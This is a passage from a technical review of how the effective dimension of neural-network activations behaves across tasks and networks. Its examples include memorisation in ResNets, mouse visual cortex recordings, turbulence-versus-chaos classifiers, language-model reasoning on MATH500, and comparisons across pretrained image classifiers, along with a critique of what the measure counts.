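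A smaller confound is that Janik and Witaszczyk used training images to measure the memorising networks but not the ordinary ones. A network can treat images it has trained on differently from new ones, so measuring both kinds of network on training images would make the comparison fairer.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) found that memorisation reduced the dimension of the regions of input space that a network confidently assigns to one class. The method takes random flat slices through the space of all possible images and finds how many dimensions a slice needs before it usually meets such a region. The fewer dimensions the region has, the more the slice needs. For a ResNet-20, the slices needed many more dimensions after training on random labels than after training on real labels, so the class regions had fewer dimensions. In Janik and Witaszczyk's networks,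 by contrast, memorisation spread the activations in the last stage over more dimensions.

### A pilot study of mouse visual cortex

The formula requires only a table of activity, so Janik and Witaszczyk also applied it to neurons in mice. They used Allen Brain Institute recordings made with two-photon calcium imaging, a microscope technique in which active neurons light up. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* describes the full collection, which covers more than 63,000 neurons in six areas of the visual cortex. Janik and Witaszczyk selected recordings with more than 50 neurons and treated time intervals as rows and neurons as columns. They divided the effective dimension by the number of neurons because that number varied between recordings.

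The mice viewed gratings (striped patterns), natural images and a film. The recordings also included "spontaneous activity", which *Saccade-Responsive Visual Cortical Neurons Do Not Exhibit Distinct Visual Response Properties* describes as activity in front of a plain grey screen. In the primary visual area (VISp) and a neighbouring lateral area (VISl), the effective dimension per neuron tended to rise with the intuitive complexity of what the mouse saw. In the rostrolateral area (VISrl), it didn't differ clearly between stimuli. Results varied widely between recording sessions in all three areas, and Janik and Witaszczyk present the study only as an illustration.

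They don't explain the rostrolateral result, which may arise because this area responds less strongly to such stimuli. *Wide-field Ca2+ imaging reveals visually evoked activity in the retrosplenial area* measured responses to three moving gratings, and the rostrolateral signal was 31% to 58% of the signal in the primary area. That experiment used a different imaging method, so it doesn't settle the question.

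The mice had no labels to learn, so the rise in the other two areas reflects the variety of the stimuli rather than the difficulty of a task. It could also come partly from sampling bias. Neurons in the primary area were active in only 0.5% to 0.9% of the time intervals, so a few rows account for most of the variance, and the measured effective dimension is probably too low. A stimulus that made the neurons fire more often would reduce this bias and raise the measured value, even if it didn't produce a wider range of activity patterns.

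## Telling turbulence from chaos, and cats from dogs

Janik and Witaszczyk compared collections of everyday images, while Whittaker and colleagues applied the effective dimension to a question from physics. Physicists call both chaotic and turbulent flows complex, but they have no agreed way to measure that complexity. Whittaker and colleagues trained copies of one network to tell images of turbulent flow from images of chaotic flow, noise, and cats or dogs, then compared how many independent features the trained copies had.

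### Chaotic and turbulent flow

A flow is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until two flows that started out nearly identical look nothing alike. Turbulent flow is also unpredictable, but it contains eddies of many sizes, and its averages follow simple laws. The Reynolds number, which is a flow's typical speed times its typical length divided by its viscosity, helps to tell the two apart. *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (Levi and Oz, 2023) gives values of 10 to 100 for chaotic flow and 1,000 or more for fully developed turbulence.

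One of the laws describes how a turbulent flow's energy is divided among waves of different lengths. Any flow pattern is a sum of such waves, and shorter waves have a larger wavenumber *k*. Over a wide range of scales, the energy at wavenumber *k* falls as *k*^(−5/3), so halving the wavelength cuts it to about a third. *Turbulence Scaling from Deep Learning Diffusion Generative Models* (Whittaker, Janik and Oz, 2023), a follow-up that trains a network to generate new images of turbulence, treats a simulation as turbulent once this law appears.

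### The images

The images show vorticity, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point, in simulated two-dimensional flows that a random force keeps stirring. Levi and Oz, who worked with the same simulations, explain that the chaotic images are snapshots taken before the turbulent scaling appears. The two classes are therefore early and late states of the same kind of simulation, so the comparison is well controlled.

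Some of the simulated fluids are incompressible, meaning that their density never changes. Others are weakly compressible, so their density varies a little from place to place.

Whittaker and colleagues also used two kinds of synthetic noise. In the first, every pixel is an independent random number, so neighbouring pixels are unrelated, which a small filter can detect. In the second, the waves have the same strengths as those of a real flow. This noise is harder to recognise because it differs from the flow only in how the waves line up. For comparison, they included the familiar task of telling cats from dogs in photographs.

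### Measuring tasks that networks find equally easy

The network was ResNet-18, a shallower relative of ResNet-56. It reached 99% or 100% accuracy on nearly every task, often within one epoch, so the tasks could not be ranked by accuracy or number of epochs. The exception was cats against dogs, where accuracy was 92.2% after 25 epochs.

For each task, Whittaker and colleagues trained the network from five random initialisations and measured the effective dimension at the end of each of the four stages, using 1,000 held-out images per class. The sample is large enough for the values they found. Even if each of the 2,000 images counted as only one sample, Page's formula gives an error of about 1% for an effective dimension of 50, provided the snapshots aren't near copies of each other.

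The table gives the results for turbulence against chaos, with standard deviations over the five runs, and two baselines.

| Network | Stage 1 (64 channels) | Stage 2 (128) | Stage 3 (256) | Stage 4 (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on turbulence against chaos | 7.5 ± 3.4 | 9.3 ± 6.8 | 3.2 ± 1.6 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| Untrained, same images | 18.3 | 36 | 50 | 44.4 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 24.4 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 42.1 |

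The trained network has a lower effective dimension than the untrained one at every stage, by a factor that grows with depth from 2.4 at stage 1 to 28 at stage 4. In Janik and Witaszczyk's ResNet-56, by contrast, the effective dimension of the last stage grew during training. Their networks had more classes to separate and trained for 100 epochs, and either difference might explain the opposite result.

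At stage 4, the effective dimension is 1.6, so one direction holds at least 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the variance. This follows because the effective dimension is never smaller than the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Neural collapse pushes the last layer of any two-class network towards an effective dimension of 1, so the low value at stage 4 is weak evidence about this particular task.

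### Features at each spatial scale

Whittaker and colleagues interpret the four values as the number of features at four spatial scales. In a standard ResNet-18, each position in the output of stage 1 depends on a patch of the image at most 43 pixels wide. This limit rises to 99 pixels after stage 2, 211 after stage 3 and 435 after stage 4. The simulated images are also 435 pixels wide, so only the last stage can combine information from the whole image.

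On this reading, a network that separates turbulence from chaos uses several features in patches up to about a quarter as wide as the image. It then merges them into about three features, and finally into just over one.

The other tasks had different profiles. For cats against dogs, the effective dimension was still high at stage 3. Cat and dog fur look much the same, so the network probably has to combine larger features, such as ears and muzzles, to tell them apart. For turbulence against cats or dogs, the effective dimension was highest at stage 1 and then fell. A small patch is usually enough to tell a photograph from a vorticity image, so the first stage nearly completes the classification and the later stages only have to pass on the result.

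The profiles therefore differ in ways that make sense for the tasks, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown. But the explanations came after the measurements, and a stricter test would be to predict the profile of a new task in advance. For example, if two classes of synthetic texture differed only in patterns 150 pixels wide, the network could not separate them at stage 2 but could at stage 3, so its effective dimension should stay high until stage 3.

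### What the network used to recognise turbulence

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with an amplitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets the position of its crests. The spectrum gives the strength of the waves at each wavelength but leaves out the phases, which determine how the waves combine into sharp edges and distinct eddies. The spectrum contains the same information as the two-point correlation, which is the average product of the vorticity at two points a given distance apart.

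Whittaker and colleagues built artificial images that kept only the Fourier spectrum of a flow. The trained network classified these images as real flows with full confidence. It had therefore relied on something simple in the spectrum, which Whittaker and colleagues identify as the two-point correlations.

A few units can compute such a feature. For two points a distance *d* apart,

average squared difference = 2 × (variance − correlation at distance *d*)

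where the correlation is not normalised. A filter can subtract one pixel from another nearby, two ReLU units can turn the difference into its absolute value, and averaging over the image then gives a number that tends to be larger when the correlation is weaker. If the two flows differ clearly at some distance, this one number could separate them. A low effective dimension is plausible for such a task.

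The raw images also support this explanation. Levi and Oz computed the pixel covariance matrix of 2,000 images from each dataset. The main part of its spectrum followed a single power law for turbulence and several for chaos, so covariances alone distinguish the two datasets.

When they treated each image as a matrix and computed its singular values, chaos and turbulence looked nearly the same, and the main difference was between compressible and incompressible fluids. A classifier that receives one image at a time could still use second-order statistics, because singular values do not determine the Fourier spectrum. Shuffling the rows of an image leaves its singular values unchanged but alters its Fourier spectrum, so the spectrum can still separate images whose singular values look alike.

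The test with artificial images proves that the spectrum is sufficient for the network's decision, but not that the network ignores phases. Testing the network on an image that combines the spectrum of a turbulent flow with the phases of a chaotic one would show which has more influence on its decision.

### Turbulence without a spectrum

Networks can learn to use phases when the spectrum is missing. In *Do Androids Dream of Magnetic Fields?*, Peek and Burkhart (2019) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two simulations of turbulent gas, one with a strong magnetic field and one with a weak one. In one version of the images, they gave every wave the same strength, which removed the spectrum and left only the phases. The network reached 99.50% accuracy on these images, compared with 97.94% on the ordinary ones. It learned much more slowly on the phase-only images, making almost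 no progress for many epochs before improving rapidly. They then examined which pixels most affected the output and found that the network relied mainly on thin, sharp ridges of dense gas.

The same treatment could show how much the low effective dimension for telling turbulence from chaos depends on an easy cue. Researchers could flatten the spectra of both classes, retrain the network and measure the effective dimension again. If it rose sharply, the original values would mostly reflect the shortcut that the spectrum provides. If the network failed to learn, the spectrum would be the only difference it could find between the classes.

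### Why one epoch may favour a simple cue

Networks tend to learn simple statistics first. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image networks trained on CIFAR-10 first classify images by their means and covariances, and use more complex statistics only later. In these simulated flows, the statistics are on average the same everywhere in an image, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on the displacement between them and is the same two-point correlation as before.

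In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested networks throughout training on artificial images that matched the means and covariances of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. These images are closely related to the spectrum-only flows. Networks classified them well early in training but lost this ability later. Belrose and colleagues also adjusted the pixel values of images from one class to match the distribution in another. The networks were most likely to assign the altered images to the new class after about 500 training steps.

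The turbulence networks may therefore have stopped learning while they still relied mainly on covariances. Longer training would not necessarily change this, because new features can do little to improve a network that already has 99% or 100% accuracy.

Telling cats from dogs is probably different. Belrose and colleagues generated images with the means and covariances of the CIFAR-10 classes, and the images looked nothing like the animals and vehicles in those classes. A network presumably needs statistics beyond the covariances to separate cats from dogs well, and these take longer to learn.

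### How firm the comparisons are

The rise from 7.5 at stage 1 to 9.3 at stage 2 is within the noise. With five runs, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4, almost twice the difference. The fall to 3.2 at stage 3 is better supported, because 3.2 is about 2.6 standard errors below the stage 1 value and 2 below the stage 2 value. This calculation treats the stages as independent, but the measurements come from the same five networks, so comparing the stages within each network could make the result stronger or weaker.

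The average at stage 2 is 9.3, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The effective dimension cannot fall below 1, so this spread also probably reflects one or two high values among the five networks. For example, four networks near 6 and one near 22 would give about the same figures. A median, or the five separate values, would describe such data better than an average.

The tasks are also hard to compare because their networks trained for different lengths of time and finished at different accuracies. Most trained for about one epoch, but those for cats against dogs trained for 25. The longer training gave them more time to add features but also gave weight decay more time to remove them, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger. Measuring the effective dimension of a turbulence network after 25 epochs would show how much the schedule matters, even though the network's accuracy would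 barely change.

Tasks differ in their images as well as their labels. Photographs of cats and dogs vary in lighting, pose and background, and these variations can occupy directions that are irrelevant to telling the animals apart. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, give evidence that this matters, although they measured intrinsic dimension instead of effective dimension. They trained six network designs on eleven image datasets, with two classes and the same number of training images in each task, until the networks fitted their data as well as they could. The intrinsic dimension in the layer where it peaked still ranged from 6 for prostate scans to 39 for ImageNet photographs. This peak was roughly double the intrinsic dimension of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89 across datasets.

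Konz and Mazurowski also found that the peak came earlier in networks for medical scans (at 35% of the network's depth on average) than in networks for natural images (57%). They suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features. This resembles the interpretation of stages as spatial scales, but the two groups overlap. The peak was at 65% for knee X-rays, the same as for CIFAR-10, and at 40% for ImageNet, the same as for brain scans.

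The four groups of simulated flows would allow a cleaner experiment. A researcher could pool the chaotic and turbulent images of both fluid types, then train one network to separate chaos from turbulence and another to separate compressible from incompressible flow. Because both networks would receive the same images, any consistent difference in effective dimension would come from the labels.

### A measure of the task, not of the flow

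The images contain plenty of variation, since the random filters of the untrained network spread them over 36 directions at stage 2 and 50 at stage 3. Training discarded most of this variation because separating the two classes does not require it. The low values in the trained network therefore do not mean that turbulence itself has only a few independent features. A network trained to predict the next moment of the flow would probably have to keep much more of the variation.

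Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, compared a network trained to predict simulated two-dimensional flow with an untrained copy. One direction in the untrained copy's activations already tracked the energy of the flow with a correlation of 0.948. The input was the velocity field, and energy is half the average squared velocity, so random filters were enough to pick it up. The trained network's activations did not meet the criteria Modgil had set in advance for being organised around fluid quantities. Another network, trained on artificial dynamics that do not follow the fluid equations, represented several of these quantities better. Modgil concludes that the structure of the activations depended more on the training objective and the network's design than on the physics.

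Other methods measure the flow itself. After a long time, a turbulent flow visits only a small part of all conceivable states, and this part is called its attractor. Cleary and Page (2025), in *Estimating the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor dimension*, estimated the attractor's dimension with autoencoders, networks that compress each snapshot into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. The dimension grew as the Reynolds number to the power 1/3, so it increased about 2.5 times between Reynolds numbers of 25 and 400, the lowest and highest they studied.

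The effective dimension of a classifier could fall as the Reynolds number rises. The flow's attractor gets larger, but the flow may also look less like a chaotic one, so fewer features would be enough to tell the two apart.

Researchers can also compute the entropy of the variance ratios from raw data, without a network, to describe a physical system directly. *Non-parametric learning critical behavior in Ising partition functions* (2023) does this for the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Its curves of entropy against temperature for grids of different sizes cross close to the temperature at which the system changes phase. *Supervised and unsupervised learning of the many-body critical phase* (2025) uses the same entropy for disordered quantum systems and divides it by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of components. With *k* components and a normalised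 entropy of *s*, the effective dimension is *k*^*s*, so 256 components and a normalised entropy of 0.5 give an effective dimension of 16.

### Related measurements on other scientific tasks

Later work on scientific data has mostly used related measures instead of the effective dimension of a classifier's layers. *Neural Network Perturbation Theory (NNPT)* (2025) compares tasks at a fixed accuracy by finding the smallest network that reaches it. The networks learn the difference between a system with an exact solution and a more complicated one. Systems between order and chaos needed the largest networks. Fully chaotic systems did not need ever larger ones, because averaging over their motion limits how much there is to learn. In both this work and the turbulence-versus-chaos task, where the effective dimension was low, an irregular system did not require a complicated network. But the effective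 dimension describes a particular trained network, not the smallest one the task requires.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) counts the directions that carry a physical quantity in networks trained on video. The procedure fits a linear formula that predicts the quantity from a layer's 1,024 activations, removes the directions the formula used, and fits another to what remains. It stops when the prediction is no better than chance. This gave 14 to 136 dimensions for an object's direction of motion and 16 to 31 for its speed, depending on the layer. It gave 1 to 15 for whether a scene was physically possible.

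These counts depend on the labels, so lighting and background do not inflate them as they can inflate the effective dimension. They do include redundant directions. Speed is a single number that one direction could represent, so when 16 to 31 directions each carry some information about it, a network may not need all of them.

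## Language models and large sets of pretrained networks

The experiments described so far trained copies of one architecture on different tasks. Two studies from 2026 measured pretrained networks instead. Masoomi and colleagues compared easy and hard questions in one language model, and they interpret a higher dimension as a sign of a harder task. Yadav compared 52 networks on the same images and interprets a higher dimension as a sign of a better network.

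### One answer as a cloud of points

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) arranged the activations from one answer in a matrix with one row per token. They defined the effective dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance.

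Masoomi and colleagues chose 86 problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, half from the lowest difficulty level and half from the highest. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 answered each problem three times, using at most 1,200 tokens. They measured a layer three quarters of the way through each network, which they fixed in advance so that they could not pick the one with the best result. Two other depths gave almost the same figures.

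| Parameters | Count, easy problems | Count, hard problems | Hard answers correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 133 | 186 | 12% | 0.90 |
| 1.5 billion | 127 | 206 | 17% | 0.94 |
| 7 billion | 155 | 285 | 48% | 0.96 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is here the probability that a randomly chosen hard problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen easy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 43 hard and 43 easy problems, an AUROC of 0.96 means that the hard problem gets the higher score in about 1,775 of the 1,849 possible pairs. Masoomi and colleagues scored each problem with a classifier fitted to the threshold counts of the other 85.

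The largest model solved nearly half of the hard problems, so its high count is not simply a result of failing to solve them. But the study tested only small models from 2024, all from one family, on a single set of problems.

### The effect of answer length

Harder problems tend to produce longer answers, and a longer answer can span more dimensions. The activations for an answer of *n* tokens span at most *n* − 1 dimensions after centring. In the extreme case where the tokens' activation vectors are all the same length and at right angles to each other, the 95% count is 190 for a 200-token answer and 380 for a 400-token answer, whatever the question.

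Masoomi and colleagues only partly checked for the effect of answer length. At 7 billion parameters, 16% of the hard answers and none of the easy ones reached the 1,200-token limit. Leaving out the truncated answers reduced the gap between hard and easy problems from 129 to 119 components, but the remaining hard answers may still have been longer. Measuring only the first 20% of each answer gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95, but 20% of a long answer is more tokens than 20% of a short one. They compared answers at fixed lengths of 64, 128 and 200 tokens only to predict whether an answer would be correct, using other features of the path, such as its average position and speed. They do not report how well length alone would predict difficulty.

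The gap between hard and easy problems is much smaller when measured by the participation ratio, at 2.5, 4.1 and 5.4 for the three models, so most of the extra components in hard answers carry little variance. Answer length could explain even this gap. Suppose the true participation ratio is 20 and neighbouring tokens are so similar that five count as one sample. The parallel-resistor rule then gives an estimate of 13.3 for a 200-token answer and 16.0 for a 400-token answer.

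Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, corrected for length in larger models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They compared six models trained to reason at length before answering with ordinary models from the same families. The tasks were 500 programming problems, 500 mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles, and the success rates of 32 models determined how difficult each problem was. For each model, they fitted a line that predicts the 90% threshold count from the logarithm of the answer's length, and then correlated what the line left unexplained with difficulty. The median correlations were:

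| Problems | Models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Reasoning | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Programming | Ordinary | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Logic puzzles | Reasoning | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Logic puzzles | Ordinary | 0.07 | −0.26 |

The results for mathematics were mixed. Much of the apparent link between difficulty and dimension in the reasoning models came from longer answers. Masoomi and colleagues used other models and compared only the two extremes of difficulty, so this doesn't refute their result, but it makes their lack of a length comparison important.

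Correcting for length can also remove part of the effect of difficulty. If a harder problem needs more steps and each step uses new features, then difficulty raises the dimension partly by making the answer longer. The uncorrected dimension would still reflect difficulty, but the number of tokens might reflect it equally well and be far easier to compute. Comparing the dimension over the first 200 tokens of easy and hard answers would directly test whether difficulty has an effect beyond length.

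*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses a similar name for a different quantity. Its intrinsic dimensionality is the number of parameters a model needs to adjust to learn a task, much like the count of Li and colleagues. Lower values were associated with better performance on new school mathematics problems.

### Fifty-two image classifiers

Yadav studied networks pretrained on ImageNet, with 1.2 million to 306 million parameters. He computed the participation ratio of each network's final representation from 2,000 images. The correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.64 on CIFAR-10.

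Network size can affect both accuracy and dimension, so it could distort this comparison. Yadav controlled for size with a partial correlation. He fitted one line that predicts accuracy from the logarithm of the number of parameters and another that predicts the participation ratio from the same logarithm, then correlated the errors of the two lines. A positive correlation means that networks with a higher dimension than expected for their size also tend to be more accurate than expected. The partial correlation was 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on CIFAR-10.

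Controlling for the number of parameters does not control for other features of the design. The number of layers had a correlation of 0.64 with ImageNet accuracy, higher than the uncorrected correlation for the final dimension. The number of channels in the final layer also differs between designs and limits how high the dimension can be.

Yadav also found that more accurate networks reduce the dimension more between their first and last layers. This is compatible with the main result if the dimension of the first layer rises with accuracy even faster than that of the last. The reduction may then reflect how a network's design treats raw pixels as much as how well the network has learned.

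### Related networks as samples

The 52 networks belong to only 13 families, and members of a family share most of their design and often their training recipe. Both SqueezeNets have an accuracy of about 58%, while all four ConvNeXts are between 82% and 86%. A correlation across such a set may mostly reflect differences between a few designs.

If the 52 networks were independent, a partial correlation of 0.67 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.80. If each family counted as a single sample, the interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.90. The correct interval is probably somewhere between these two. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows how strong the dependence between models can be. The mistakes of 17 models that process images and text had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The participation ratio of the mistakes was only 2.86, so by that measure the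 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, grouped 260 vision models by architecture, width and type of training, and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole groups instead of single models. They used RankMe, the entropy count based on singular values, instead of the participation ratio. RankMe's correlation with accuracy across all the models was weak, between 0.09 and 0.46 on six datasets. The correlation was much stronger within a single type of architecture, where it was significant in 23 of 24 comparisons.

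But wider networks can have a higher RankMe just because they have more channels. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of channels, only one of the 24 comparisons still showed a significant positive correlation, and several showed a negative one. RankMe may therefore have predicted accuracy mainly because it was higher in wider networks, and Yadav's result should be checked in the same way.

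By contrast, networks with a lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on all six datasets across all the models, as Ansuini and colleagues had found for a smaller set. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same on ImageNet in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, but the relationship weakened when they estimated the dimension from larger neighbourhoods.

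The same network can have a high participation ratio and a low intrinsic dimension. Suppose each of 1,000 classes forms a tight cluster, and the clusters' centres spread over hundreds of directions. The participation ratio is high because it mostly reflects the centres. The intrinsic dimension is low because an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster.

### A correlation that changes sign

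Yadav also trained eight language models to label film reviews as positive or negative. Here, models with a *lower* final dimension tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. The most accurate model had a participation ratio of 1.27 and an accuracy of 95.3%, and the least accurate had 4.43 and 83.5%. On a three-class task, the correlation across four models was −0.94.

Neural collapse is one possible explanation. When *K* classes collapse fully, their dimension is *K* − 1, which is 1 for two classes, 2 for three and 999 for ImageNet. The language models were mostly above this limit, so separating the classes better would lower their dimension. ImageNet classifiers are probably far below it, so separating the classes better could raise theirs. Eleven networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, where the limit is 9, fit this pattern. Their dimension rose from 1.9 in the least accurate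 network to 4.2 in the most accurate.

However, the pattern is not reliable. The ResNet-18 in that group had a dimension of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4%. Another ResNet-18, which Yadav trained on CIFAR-10 for a different experiment, had a dimension of 9.8 and an accuracy of 86.8%.

Yadav did not measure accuracy for the 15 language models that generate text. He reports a correlation of 0.69 between the final dimension and the logarithm of the ratio of final to first dimension. Some correlation is likely because the final dimension appears in both quantities, and the correlation doesn't show that either one predicts performance.

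### Adding noise and removing directions

To test whether dimension affects accuracy, Yadav first added random noise to the final representations of trained CIFAR-10 networks. In a ResNet-18, this raised the dimension from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Across three networks and several noise levels, the change in dimension had a correlation of −0.94 with the change in accuracy. A DenseNet-121 lost 75.7 points, while the two ResNets lost less than 2 each. Three other kinds of noise gave similar correlations in the ResNet-18.

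Yadav concludes that a worse geometry causes a loss of accuracy. But noise both spreads the points over more directions, which raises the dimension, and pushes some of them across class boundaries, which causes mistakes. Dimension and the number of mistakes would therefore rise together even if dimension had no effect on accuracy.

A different intervention could separate them. The final linear layer of the ResNet-18 has 512 inputs and ten outputs, so its outputs depend on at most ten input directions. Adding noise only along the other 502 could raise the effective dimension by hundreds without changing any prediction.

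In the second experiment, Yadav removed the weakest principal components. Keeping 95% of the variance took 16 of the 512 components and lowered the dimension from 9.8 to 8.8, while accuracy stayed within 0.1 points. Keeping 80% left 8 components and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Yadav describes the first reduction as an improvement in geometry. Accuracy did not improve, but the experiment does show that the network can do without the weak directions. Accuracy fell once fewer than nine components remained, and nine is the number of dimensions that ten fully collapsed classes occupy.

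The two experiments also don't support the comparison between networks. A higher dimension went with better accuracy across the ImageNet classifiers but with worse accuracy when Yadav added noise, so dimension doesn't have a consistent effect on accuracy.

### Predicting which network will be useful

Dimension has some support as a guide to quality beyond the RankMe results of Garrido and colleagues. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares 108 small language models by the effective rank of the weight matrix that turns the last layer's output into a score for each token. This rank describes weights, not activations, and it helped to predict performance but did not determine it.

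The effective dimension can also rise as a network gets worse. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) kept training a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the same eight examples until its loss on new text was 75% higher than a healthy copy's. The effective dimension of its last layer, computed with the same entropy formula that Janik and Witaszczyk use, was 329, compared with 175 in the healthy copy, and RankMe rose too. When Wang instead damaged the model with a very high learning rate, the effective dimension hardly changed, and RankMe with the mean subtracted fell.

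Wang also found that the effective dimension can be uninformative in the middle layers of a healthy language model. In one such layer, one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance, so the effective dimension was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024. Scaling every token's activations to the same length raised it to 309. Researchers studying language models therefore need to state whether they rescaled the activations this way.

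Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested RankMe on artificial images generated from three known quantities, to check how much of that information a network kept. Partway through nine of ten training runs, a linear formula became much worse at recovering the quantities, while RankMe kept rising. The version of the network with the highest RankMe always came from after the decline began. The networks were small and trained with one simplified method, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

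*Manekko* (2026), a study of networks for 3D medical scans, also found that effective rank did not predict performance. It gives the same reason as Kakati, which is that effective rank measures how evenly the representations are spread but not whether that spread is useful.

### Harder task or better network

The two interpretations are compatible if dimension depends on both the task and the network. A harder question may need more directions in the same network, and a better network may represent more of the differences between the same images.

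In all three models that Masoomi and colleagues measured, hard problems had a higher count than easy ones. On hard problems, the count and accuracy both rose with model size. On easy problems, the count fell from 133 to 127 between the two smaller models, although accuracy rose from 64% to 85%. The count thus differed more consistently between tasks than between networks, though answer length could explain part of the difference between tasks. Layer width also grows from 896 to 3,584 units, which could raise the count in the largest model.

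A single count cannot separate the effect of model size from that of problem difficulty. The largest model's count on easy problems, 155, is higher than the smallest model's count on easy problems but lower than its count on hard ones.

Comparing tasks requires the same weights, layer, formula and number of rows, and for language models the same number of tokens in each answer. Comparing networks requires the same inputs and labels, and the networks should come from one family and have equally wide final layers. Janik and Witaszczyk trained a new network for every task, as did Whittaker and colleagues, so the weights changed along with the task. Keeping the architecture and training procedure fixed reduces this problem but does not remove it, as seen in the networks that failed to learn random labels.

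## Whether the number counts the features that separate the classes

Whittaker and colleagues interpret the effective dimension as a count of a layer's independent features. The formula uses neither the labels nor the weights of the next layer, so in a classifier it cannot show whether those features separate the classes. Ten uncorrelated channels of equal variance have an effective dimension of 10 whether the next layer uses all ten or only one.

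Any link between the number and the features in use must therefore come from training. Weight decay and the noise of stochastic gradient descent tend to shrink directions that do not reduce the loss. Even if they did this perfectly, so that every remaining direction was useful, the count could still be wrong for at least four reasons.

### Strong and weak features

A feature's share of the variance can differ greatly from its importance to the output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small fully connected network to compute two features of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy feature was the value of one of the numbers, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

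The two features have the same role in the last hidden layer, since a linear layer reads each one out as a separate yes-or-no answer. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance there and the hard one for about 5%.

If these two features were the only source of variance, the effective dimension would be 1.36. But almost half of the variance comes from other directions, and if it were spread evenly over 20 of them, the effective dimension would be about 9. The two outputs can depend on only two directions, so neither 1.36 nor 9 is the right count.

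Part of the gap arises because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, so its variance spreads over several patterns. A feature present in 10% of the training inputs accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly.

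The network fully used the weak direction. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the difference between the activations with and without a feature. This reversed the network's answer for that feature and left the other answer unchanged unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller shift than reversing the easy one.

The bias does not always favour the easy feature. Residual networks that classified both colour and shape gave more variance to shape, although they learned colour faster. Networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, slightly favoured the hard feature when training also used moderate dropout, which switches off random units. No fixed correction would therefore work for every network.

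The 2025 paper also gives the best reply to this objection, which is that ignoring variance would introduce another bias because many directions are only noise. In the network above, only two directions of the last hidden layer affect the answers.

In a linear layer, each direction contributes its variance times the square of its weight to an output's variance. A direction with a tenth of another's variance therefore contributes as much if its weight is about 3.2 times as large. The effective dimension depends on the variances but not on the weights.

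### The scale of a channel

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two uncorrelated channels with a variance of 1 each have an effective dimension of 2. Rescaling one of them this way changes the variances to 100 and 1 and lowers the effective dimension to 1.06.

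*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studies, in general, the changes to a layer's representation that can be undone by adjusting the next layer's weights. For ReLU networks, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), these changes consist of reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive number. The effective dimension has different symmetries. Reordering the channels leaves it unchanged, but rescaling them can change it. It is also unaffected by rotations, which the next layer of a ReLU network generally cannot undo.

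One remedy is to divide each channel by its standard deviation before applying the formula. The two channels then have an effective dimension of 2 at any scale. But two strong channels and 98 barely active ones, all uncorrelated, would have an effective dimension of 100. Another remedy is to multiply each channel by the length of its vector of outgoing weights. Rescaling does not change this product, and a channel that the next layer doesn't use adds nothing to the effective dimension. This version would come closer to measuring what the network uses, but it requires the next layer's weights.

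Batch normalisation, a step in many image networks, only partly fixes the scale of each channel. It subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 therefore no longer changes the output, but multiplying the learned scale and shift by 10 still makes it 10 times larger. Skip connections also constrain the scale because they add the outputs of successive cells channel by channel, so rescaling a channel in ResNet-56 would mean rescaling it in at least every cell of a stage.

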